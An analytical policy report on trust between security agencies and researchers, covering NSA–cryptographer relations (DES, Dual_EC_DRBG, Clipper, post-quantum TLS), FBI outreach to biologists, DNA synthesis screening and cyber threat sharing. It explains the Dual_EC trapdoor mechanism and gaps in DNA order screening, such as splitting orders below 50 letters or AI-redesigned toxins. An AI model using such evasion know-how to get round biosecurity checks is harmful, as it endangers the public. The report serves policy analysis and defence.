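They were wrong about the tables. Coppersmith revealed that by 1974 the IBM team knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which outside researchers published only around 1990. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The key changes both messages in a pair the same way, so it doesn't affect the difference between them as they enter a table. If a table often turns one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow the pattern from round to round and work out parts of the key. IBM chose tables in which no such pattern has more than a one in four chance of getting through. The chances multiply, so a pattern that must pass through 20 tables survives at most about once in a trillion attempts. The attack needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break DES,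 which makes it impractical.

IBM kept quiet about this after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked against many other codes. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but by then independent researchers had found that the tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have helped, while Coppersmith gives most of the credit to IBM.

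In 1977, outsiders could not tell which secret was helpful and which was harmful. A Senate committee investigated the accusations and cleared the NSA, but this reassured few academics. The agency could not earn trust for any help it had given until someone else discovered the attack.

### A threatening letter and two secrecy orders

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA accepted that they had found it without classified information, but still regarded it as classified. According to Stanford Magazine, Hellman had earlier tried to avoid subjects the agency considered sensitive, but its staff would not tell him which they were.

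In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented his students' work while they stood on the stage, because a long court case would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor.

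In April 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his new encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to appeal. The same month, the inventors of a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radio received a similar order. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that nobody told them who had requested it.

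Inman had made the request. A reader's comment under *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an internal account of his decision. The NSA's research staff and the staff who protect American communications opposed secrecy, and one senior official pointed out that much of the technology was already public. The agency's operations staff wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". After protests in the press, the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and the scrambler's in October.

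Academics believed the NSA was campaigning against them, although Meyer had acted alone and the agency's staff disagreed about the scrambler. The NSA gained little, since the symposium went ahead and both inventions became public.

### Inman's turn to dialogue

Inman had become director just as Meyer sent his letter. He first considered a law that would have let a new board suppress sensitive information about codes for up to five years, but it had no chance in Congress. He also travelled to California to ask academics why they were working on codes at all. At Berkeley, he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. After that, Inman and the faculty began to discuss compromises.

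Before the trip, Inman had thought that almost nobody except governments and drug dealers bought encryption. The academics told him that companies would soon need it to protect their computers and that the government was not going to supply it. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by any NSA director and called for a dialogue. This overture won him some trust, but in the same speech he denied that the agency had weakened DES, and that denial later made people trust the agency less.

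A dispute over funding followed in 1980, when Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA public-key system, applied to the National Science Foundation for grants. The NSA thought publishing the results could harm national security, and proposed to fund the work in the foundation's place. Adleman feared that his work would then be classified. The foundation paid for both projects, but Adleman had to report any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this clause and negotiated a different one. MIT already did something similar voluntarily, sending its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment, but it did not want such review to be an obligation.

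A 1981 report published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, criticised federal policy for resting on an "adversary relationship" with outside cryptographers. It argued that poorly secured civilian communications could themselves endanger national security.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. None of them sought a security clearance for the work. They considered making review compulsory and rejected it, partly because without clearances they could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. In 1981 they recommended a trial that worked as follows:

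1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and then announced which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
2. An author who was willing sent a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency returned the paper promptly, with any request for changes, cuts or delay, and explained its reasons as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people. The NSA's director chose two of them and the president's science adviser chose three.
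5. The author and the journal made the final decision, and neither had to comply.

Gregory Breit's 1940 scheme gave control to physicists and stopped papers before publication, whereas the NSA could only make requests. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and raised concerns about two, and that everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases.

Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that researchers in several other fields should accept something similar. Davida had reason to worry, but the review never became compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, complained that a paper reporting a radical breakthrough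 could reach a journal's referees before the agency had time to object.

Inman told Stanford Magazine that the system lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect. Both may be true, if the NSA still invited authors to submit papers but few did. The council also found that the agency had asked for few changes and had not discouraged academic research in the long run. That is encouraging, though authors with worrying results may have been the least likely to submit them.

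Wallerstein listed the conditions that made the scheme practical. Only a few dozen people did this research, most of them colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it understood the papers, few of which caused any difficulty. AI is a far larger research field, so an agency that wanted to copy the scheme would have to limit it to a handful of developers or a narrow range of findings.

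The agency built other ties in these years. It began awarding grants for unclassified research, and Hellman was one of the first to apply. When the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, the NSA helped get it lifted. From 1990 the agency invited outstanding mathematics students to spend a summer working on its problems. Its in-house journal Cryptolog credited this programme with making the agency better known among young mathematicians.

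Hellman and Inman both later had doubts about how they had behaved. Hellman told the magazine that he had acted more out of ego than from any judgement of what was right, although he would still have done most of what he did. Inman found that foreign governments adopted the new codes more slowly than he had feared. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said that, given the choice again, he would want strong encryption to reach companies quickly.

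### The Corson report and Directive 189

In 1982 the government was worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, heard classified briefings and concluded that a great deal of technology was leaking but that very little of it leaked through open science. According to the National Research Council, the panel's main argument was that secrecy would slow American science and eventually weaken the country's security.

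The Corson report said that most university research should be free of restrictions and that the government should classify the small part that clearly needed secrecy. Between the two it allowed a narrow grey area. Research fell into it only if it met all of these conditions:

- The technology was developing fast, with little time between the basic science and its use.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and concerned methods of production.
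- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near future.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

The panel suggested that contracts for government-funded research in the grey area let officials see a manuscript when the journal did and give them 60 days to request changes. The university would keep the right to publish unless the government formally classified the work.

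President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, set a simpler rule for federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. The government must classify any research that needs control for national security, and officials may not restrict unclassified research except where a statute allows it. The rule raised trust by making the government's behaviour predictable, because researchers could find out before starting a project whether it was secret, and officials could not invent an intermediate category afterwards.

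The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes research that companies keep to themselves, which includes much of what frontier AI developers know. Its exception for statutes also left export law in place. As late as 1996, exporters needed a munitions licence for most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits.

### The Clipper chip

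By the 1990s, American companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and the NSA and the FBI argued in public for limits. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reports that the computer industry had come to lead the field and had more or less pushed the NSA into explaining itself.

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that scrambled calls with DES. The following April the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper that used a secret NSA algorithm stronger than DES. Each chip had its own key, and two government offices would each hold half of a copy of that key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. NIST said the aim was to meet the need for privacy while preserving lawful wiretaps.

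The government knew that people would distrust a secret algorithm, so it let five outside cryptographers examine it. They reported in 1993 that they found no significant weakness. This was a reasonable way to check classified work, much like JASON's, and the algorithm has held up fairly well since the NSA published it in 1998. But people objected mainly to the government holding the keys, which the review of the mathematics did not address. According to the National Research Council, nearly all the written comments NIST received opposed the standard, but NIST adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard.

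That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data police were supposed to use to identify a chip. The user would then have the strong encryption without giving police a way to wiretap it. Few private customers bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up on the plan.

Officials had asked for comments and then ignored nearly all of them, which made the consultation look insincere. Relations improved when the government loosened export controls, most of them in 2000. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, while its defensive staff quietly helped make civilian networks more secure.

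### A suspect random number generator

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

The generator keeps a secret internal number, *s*, which changes at every step. It also uses two fixed and public points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplies *s* by *Q* to produce its output and *s* by *P* to produce the next internal number. The two points should be unrelated. But whoever chose them could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could then multiply an output, *sQ*, by *d*. The answer is *sP*, which gives the next internal number and with it everything the generator will produce from then on. (The real generator discards a few bits of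 each output, so the attacker has to try some tens of thousands of possibilities, which a computer does quickly.)

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had such a number, and nobody outside could check, because finding *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is infeasible. NIST left the generator in the standard.

In September 2013 newspapers published stories based on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* relays the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's summary that by 2013 the NSA was spending a quarter of a billion dollars a year to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" systems and make them exploitable. *The New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm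 that the agency had engineered the weakness in the 2006 standard. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

Within days of the first stories, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft of a revised standard. That year, a panel of outside experts, including Rivest, reviewed NIST's procedures and found that people had warned NIST about the generator several times while it was writing the standard. The panel did not want to end NIST's consultation with the NSA, which the law requires. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and that it keep a public record of how it reached its decisions.

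The NSA has never admitted to a trapdoor. Its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the generator as soon as researchers showed that a trapdoor was possible, and called its failure to do so regrettable. The published evidence for a deliberate weakness is strong but circumstantial. Others did exploit the design. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that intruders had replaced Juniper's version of *Q* with their own, which would have let them read private traffic.

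The NSA had given NIST useful advice for decades, so NIST had reason to trust it, and that trust made the generator possible. This is the danger in the trust game above, where an agency's good conduct in small matters is weak evidence of how it will treat a very valuable secret.

### Open competitions

NIST had already found a way to choose a standard without relying on the agency's word. DES was ageing, and in 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose a replacement. They had to publish their designs and explain their choices, whereas IBM had not explained how it chose the tables in DES. Fifteen designs qualified. The competitors and other researchers spent the next two years trying to break them and presented their results at public conferences. NIST narrowed the field to five and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which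 became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in 2001. The NSA contributed tests, and in 2003 it approved AES for protecting classified information. Because a flaw in AES could then have exposed that information, the approval was credible evidence that the NSA believed the design was sound.

NIST used the same approach for later standards. In 2016 it began a competition for post-quantum public-key systems, meant to resist a powerful quantum computer that could break today's systems. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round. Two promising ones failed in 2022, after years of review. One researcher recovered a key for the signature scheme Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop, and two other researchers broke a method called SIKE in about an hour. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys.

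Open scrutiny can miss a flaw for years, but it lets rivals with strong reasons to find flaws look for them, and participants do not have to trust one another. It suits codes because a good code stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. AI developers could run open competitions for ways to test models or detect misuse, but not for model weights or weapon recipes, because publishing those would itself cause harm.

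### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

The open competition that selected ML-KEM did not settle how people would use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the rules for TLS, which protects connections to websites. Most of the experts involved favour a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method. LWN, a news site about free software, says a hybrid remains secure as long as either part does. The dispute is over a draft that would also allow ML-KEM alone.

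*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) accuses the working group's chairs of declaring a consensus for this draft when none existed. Bernstein then took the matter to a higher body, the IAB. *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) argues that the draft creates security risks and violates the group's charter. He blames the NSA's influence. Bernstein is an accomplished cryptographer and a longtime opponent of the government, which he sued in the 1990s for the right to publish encryption software.

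Other participants reject his account. In October 2025 Rich Salz wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the draft had seen "zero uptake". Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, replied that current use mattered little, because the government's purchasing rules could force suppliers to adopt the method later. The NSA has said it is confident in ML-KEM and does not require hybrids in the systems it oversees. The French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend hybrids.

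In the summer of 2026, the working group was holding its third call for opinions, with a deadline of 8 July. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew's appeal to fellow opponents, gives the result of the second call as 22 to 21 against publication. The IETF does not decide by counting votes, but such a close split makes it hard to claim a consensus.

Nobody has published a practical attack on ML-KEM's design, which came mostly from researchers in Europe. The failure of SIKE is a good reason to keep the older method as a backup, whatever the NSA intends. The agency may support the simpler option for innocent reasons, such as lower cost and fewer things to go wrong, but after Dual_EC_DRBG many cryptographers are unwilling to assume so.

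Relations have not broken down altogether. In 2020 the NSA admitted Diffie to its Cryptologic Hall of Honor, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, which Bomgardner wrote for the agency's history centre. The agency's staff are also more open about where they work. Meyer gave only his home address in 1977, while the NSA employee who supported the TLS draft used his work email address, which Andrew's appeal cited as a reason to oppose the draft.

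## How did biologists come to work with the FBI and biosecurity officials?

Before 2001 most university biologists had little to do with security agencies. When they worried about the dangers of their work, they usually thought of accidents. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily paused some of these experiments the year before. Participants agreed that most could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines along those lines. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. This may have seemed reasonable because a treaty banning such weapons came into force the following month,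 but the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens, and the FBI began to look for suspects among biologists.

### Two prosecutions

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents investigated. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said that agents had pressed him into it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. Before the trial, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general that the case might discourage scientists from working on defences against bioterrorism. A jury acquitted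 Butler of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of these concerned payments for drug trials that he had kept from his university, and three a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He received a two-year prison sentence.

Steve Kurtz taught art at the State University of New York at Buffalo and used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure in her sleep, and he called emergency services. The police noticed his laboratory equipment and told the FBI, whose agents searched the house in protective suits and took away his bacteria. A grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how a geneticist had helped him buy $256 worth of bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

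Both investigations began when the future defendant asked for help or reported a problem. Butler had broken some rules, and no government could have ignored missing plague bacteria so soon after the anthrax letters, but other biologists could still conclude, like the wary developer in the trust game above, that it was safer to say nothing. A reader with a military background wrote to The Scientist that researchers would be justifiably reluctant to work with the FBI until it changed the procedures behind the Kurtz case, and that better public relations would not help.

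### The "new FBI"

The FBI created a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006. *One Health security lessons from a year-long webinar series* explains that each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a coordinator who handles chemical, biological and nuclear cases with local police and health officials. The coordinator is also a named contact for scientists and companies. The FBI trains alongside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because nobody knows at first whether a strange outbreak is natural, an accident or an attack.

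In August 2009 the FBI held a meeting in San Francisco with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and two government departments. At the conferences and informal visits that followed, officials explained their worries and scientists described their work. Edward You, the agent who guided much of this, told Lempinen, in *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach*, that he wanted scientists and security officials to promote "a culture of responsibility". He had been a laboratory researcher, so he could show what Mayer and colleagues call ability, which the agents in Buffalo had lacked.

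Agents also attended iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living things, where they talked to students about misuse and told them whom to contact. The competition developed strict checks of its own. According to *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, organisers and judges review each team's materials and planned experiments, a safety and security committee reviews them again, and a commercial partner screens for hazards. The FBI therefore deserves only part of the credit for the students' good habits.

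Amateur biologists, who work in garages and shared community laboratories, were harder to win over. *A Feral Science?* explains that the FBI saw them as a potential threat because no university or company supervised them. In 2012 the FBI invited them to a three-day meeting in Walnut Creek, California, where agents stood up and testified that they belonged to the "new FBI", an intelligence organisation, and not the old one that broke down doors. O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the “New FBI”* sums up the change as "the new FBI wants to get to know you" and compares the mood at the meeting to that of an evangelical church.

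The amateurs could take that as a promise or a threat. An intelligence organisation gets to know people in order to classify them by risk, so the same conversation could be both outreach and surveillance. Amateurs who described a friend's project to a friendly agent couldn't know what the agent would write down. Unlike pilots, who could report their mistakes to NASA, biologists had to report to people who could arrest them. Scholars including Sara Tocchetti and Sara Angeli Aguiton, who studied the relationship in 2015, have described how community laboratories came to police one another informally, sometimes with the FBI's help. Many Europeans did not embrace the arrangement even when they attended the meetings, because they remembered what had happened to Kurtz.

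Some researchers also thought the FBI was focusing its outreach on the wrong people. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the danger from garage biologists as one of several myths about the field. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* criticises policymakers for assuming that only outsiders are dangerous and that anyone working in a government, university or company laboratory is legitimate. The anthrax letters support this criticism. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in recent American history came from a government scientist, whom outreach to amateur biologists at Walnut Creek would not have reached.

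### The bird flu papers

A separate dispute tested whether scientists and officials could agree on what to publish. The government had created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on dual-use biology. The board could only make recommendations, and Directive 189 gave officials little power to restrict unclassified research.

By 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The NIH had funded both projects. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against publishing the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.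 CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the NIH agreed and that the journals *Science* and *Nature* voluntarily held the papers back.

The advice assumed that somebody could still give the full details to people who needed them. Health laboratories in countries with infected poultry wanted to know which mutations to look for, and vaccine researchers wanted the details for their own reasons. Officials struggled to build a system for sharing them. They had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and who would judge the requests. Export rules exempt published research, but they could apply to details left out of the papers, and American freedom of information law might have forced the government to release whatever it kept. Even if officials had solved these problems, the details would have gone to so many laboratories that they might have leaked anyway.

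A World Health Organization panel backed full publication in February 2012, as MDedge reports. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supports publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, supports publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. Both papers appeared within three months.

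According to an NIH statement, the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and "relevant security information". Some of this was a good reason to reconsider. Fouchier's revision, for example, made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. But outsiders could not weigh the security information. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The board also had fewer options than before. In December it could recommend something between secrecy and publication, but by March that option had more or less disappeared because no one had found a way to share the details.

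The government has since tried harder to control experiments before they start. It announced a policy on reviewing dual-use research the day before the board's reversal. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that includes work that makes a pathogen spread more easily and could have serious consequences for society, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for a group that campaigns against such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If an experiment is never funded, nobody has to decide whether to withhold its results, but health laboratories also lose any warning those results might have given.

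### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They email a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. In 2002, scientists in New York state showed that this could be dangerous by building live poliovirus from purchased DNA and a published sequence.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies responded. Some began to check orders on their own. A 2004 law gave them another reason to do so. It set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making smallpox without permission, and its definition of the virus was so broad that it might have covered the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 seven firms formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to head off more laws like that one. They worked out a protocol with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders.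 The consortium relied on volunteers and faded away, but in 2009 five firms founded a successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's rules.

Under those rules and the government's guidance, a company handles an order roughly as follows:

1. Software compares the DNA, and the proteins it could produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. The company verifies who the customer is and checks the name against lists of sanctioned people and organisations.
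3. If the software finds a match, a human expert examines it. The company asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer works somewhere with a legitimate use for it.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it. If it still has doubts, it calls the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office.

Warning signs in an order include a project that does not fit the customer's job, and odd requests about payment or delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies detect suspicious orders and governments find out whether a bad actor is behind them. Companies know little about a buyer's other activities, while an FBI agent who may know about those never sees the order unless someone calls.

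Epstein and colleagues point out that companies find it difficult to report customers to the police because customers expect their supplier to protect their trade secrets. Screening also costs money, mostly for the experts who review matches, while the price of DNA keeps falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that didn't use experts. Critics called it less effective than the screening many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months, which Gordon and colleagues' model of free riding would not have predicted.

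Outsiders have occasionally tested the system. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name and a London home address to buy 78 letters (chemical units of DNA) of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. The fragment was harmless, and companies did not normally screen pieces that short. The J. Craig Venter Institute reported in 2015 that compliance with the government's voluntary guidance was widespread. But in a tougher test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. The buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation and the fragments were legal to sell, so a careful expert might have approved some of the orders, but that could hardly explain why nearly all of them were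 filled.

AI also makes screening harder, because most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. They had first warned the software's makers privately, which gave the makers time to improve it. A non-profit organisation in Geneva keeps the riskiest data and vets everyone who asks for it, an arrangement *Science* accepted when it published the paper. Officials had failed to build a similar system for the bird flu papers. It was easier this time because far fewer people needed the data, and nobody needed it to look for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

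### From an honour system to a rule

The government's 2010 guidance was voluntary, and so was a broader version in 2023. President Biden's order on AI that October led to a stricter framework, due to take effect in April 2025, that required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that declared they were screening. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before officials had produced the standards and stress tests it called for, and in May he ordered a replacement for the framework.

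The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use NIST-verified software to check every order of 50 letters or more, and NIST will send test orders to see whether the checks work. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

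The new policy also changes how reports reach the FBI. Until now, each company decided for itself whether to report a concern. The screening service will now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The FBI should hear about more orders as a result, including those that a company would have preferred not to report. It will probably also receive many false alarms, and the coordinator who knows the local companies may be best able to sort them.

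王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives three specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money it needs. Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but warned that an attacker could buy pieces shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not cover machines already in laboratories, and that people can make a pathogen more dangerous without ordering any DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

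Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy, and many in the industry want Congress to include them. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He argues that careless companies take the business that careful ones turn away. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both chambers would require it. Mehta and Hopkins support such a law in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), but warn that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect them from competition. They add that distrust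 between the United States and China makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers, although BGI, a large Chinese supplier, has joined the consortium and says it screens.

### What the relationships achieved

There is no well-documented case of anyone using mail-order DNA in an attack, but this is weak evidence that the FBI's contacts or the companies' checks prevented one. Few people have tried to make biological weapons, and a person who obtained the right DNA would still need skills that are hard to learn from a manual. There are also other ways to get a pathogen. When a company refuses an order, it often never finds out whether the customer was a terrorist or a student who filled in the form badly. There is also no public record of how many calls companies and amateurs have made to FBI coordinators, or of what the agents found.

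The change in behaviour is easier to see. Companies that had no agreed procedure now share one and have a number to call. The 2023 test is the best evidence of a change at the FBI. Twenty years after its agents descended on a professor who had reported missing plague vials, the FBI approved a plan to buy pieces of a pandemic virus in secret, so that researchers could find the gaps before a criminal did. Such a test would have been hard to arrange between strangers. It also showed that goodwill was not enough, since nearly all the suppliers shipped the fragments despite having had FBI contacts for years.

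More tests would show whether screening is improving. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that their organisation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless. Publishing each company's score would reveal this, so the public may see only an average.

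## Has the sharing of cyber threat information between companies and government worked?

Companies and agencies have exchanged far more warnings about hacking than about biology, because a large bank fends off intruders every day, while a DNA company may see a suspicious order a few times a year. Congress has ordered regular audits of one of the channels they use to share hacking warnings.

### How an ISAC works

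In 1998 President Clinton asked the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up centres for exchanging warnings. These became the ISACs. Banks opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and it now has roughly 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries. A warning typically moves through it like this:

1. A bank's security staff find a malicious email. They record the sender's address, the link inside and a digital fingerprint of the attachment.
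2. The bank submits these to the centre, without its name if it prefers, and adds a colour code for how far the report may travel. Red means only the people addressed, and clear means anyone.
3. The centre's analysts remove anything that would identify the bank or its customers. They check whether other members have seen the same email and add what they know about who sends it and how to block it.
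4. Members receive an alert, and many load the addresses straight into their security software.
5. Other members reply with what they have seen. The centre can pass the report to government, and it relays agencies' warnings to its members.

Anonymity addresses several fears that make companies keep quiet about attacks, because competitors and customers can learn about the email without learning which company was attacked.

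The banks' centre was severely tested in 2012 and 2013, when hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of dozens of American financial firms with traffic. Banks that were hit early told those next in line which addresses the attacks came from and which defences had worked. The hackers made this easier by announcing many of their targets in advance. Banks also have money for security staff, and they have reason to help each other because a panic at one bank can spread to others. In 2014 their regulators recommended that they join the centre. Even so, eight of the largest banks founded a separate, smaller centre in 2016 for their closest work with the government.

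The water industry's ISAC is much weaker. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most serving fewer than 10,000 people, and only a few hundred belong. Utilities in different towns do not compete for customers, so the commercial rivalry in the economists' models cannot explain the low membership. Many utilities have no dedicated computer security staff, so if they paid the membership fee, no one would have time to read the alerts. In July 2026 hackers attacked water and wastewater systems in several states, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

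### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) in December 2015. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with government. A cyber threat indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as an address that sends malicious email or a method of breaking into a program. A defensive measure detects or stops an attack without damaging anyone else's system. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

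An AI developer could use the Act to report hackers probing its servers, but probably not to report that its model helps people design biological viruses, because that is not a threat to a computer system.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue a company for monitoring its own systems, or for sharing information, in the ways the Act allows.
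- Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law.
- Journalists and rivals cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- A company that shares a document keeps its trade secrets and its lawyers' confidentiality.

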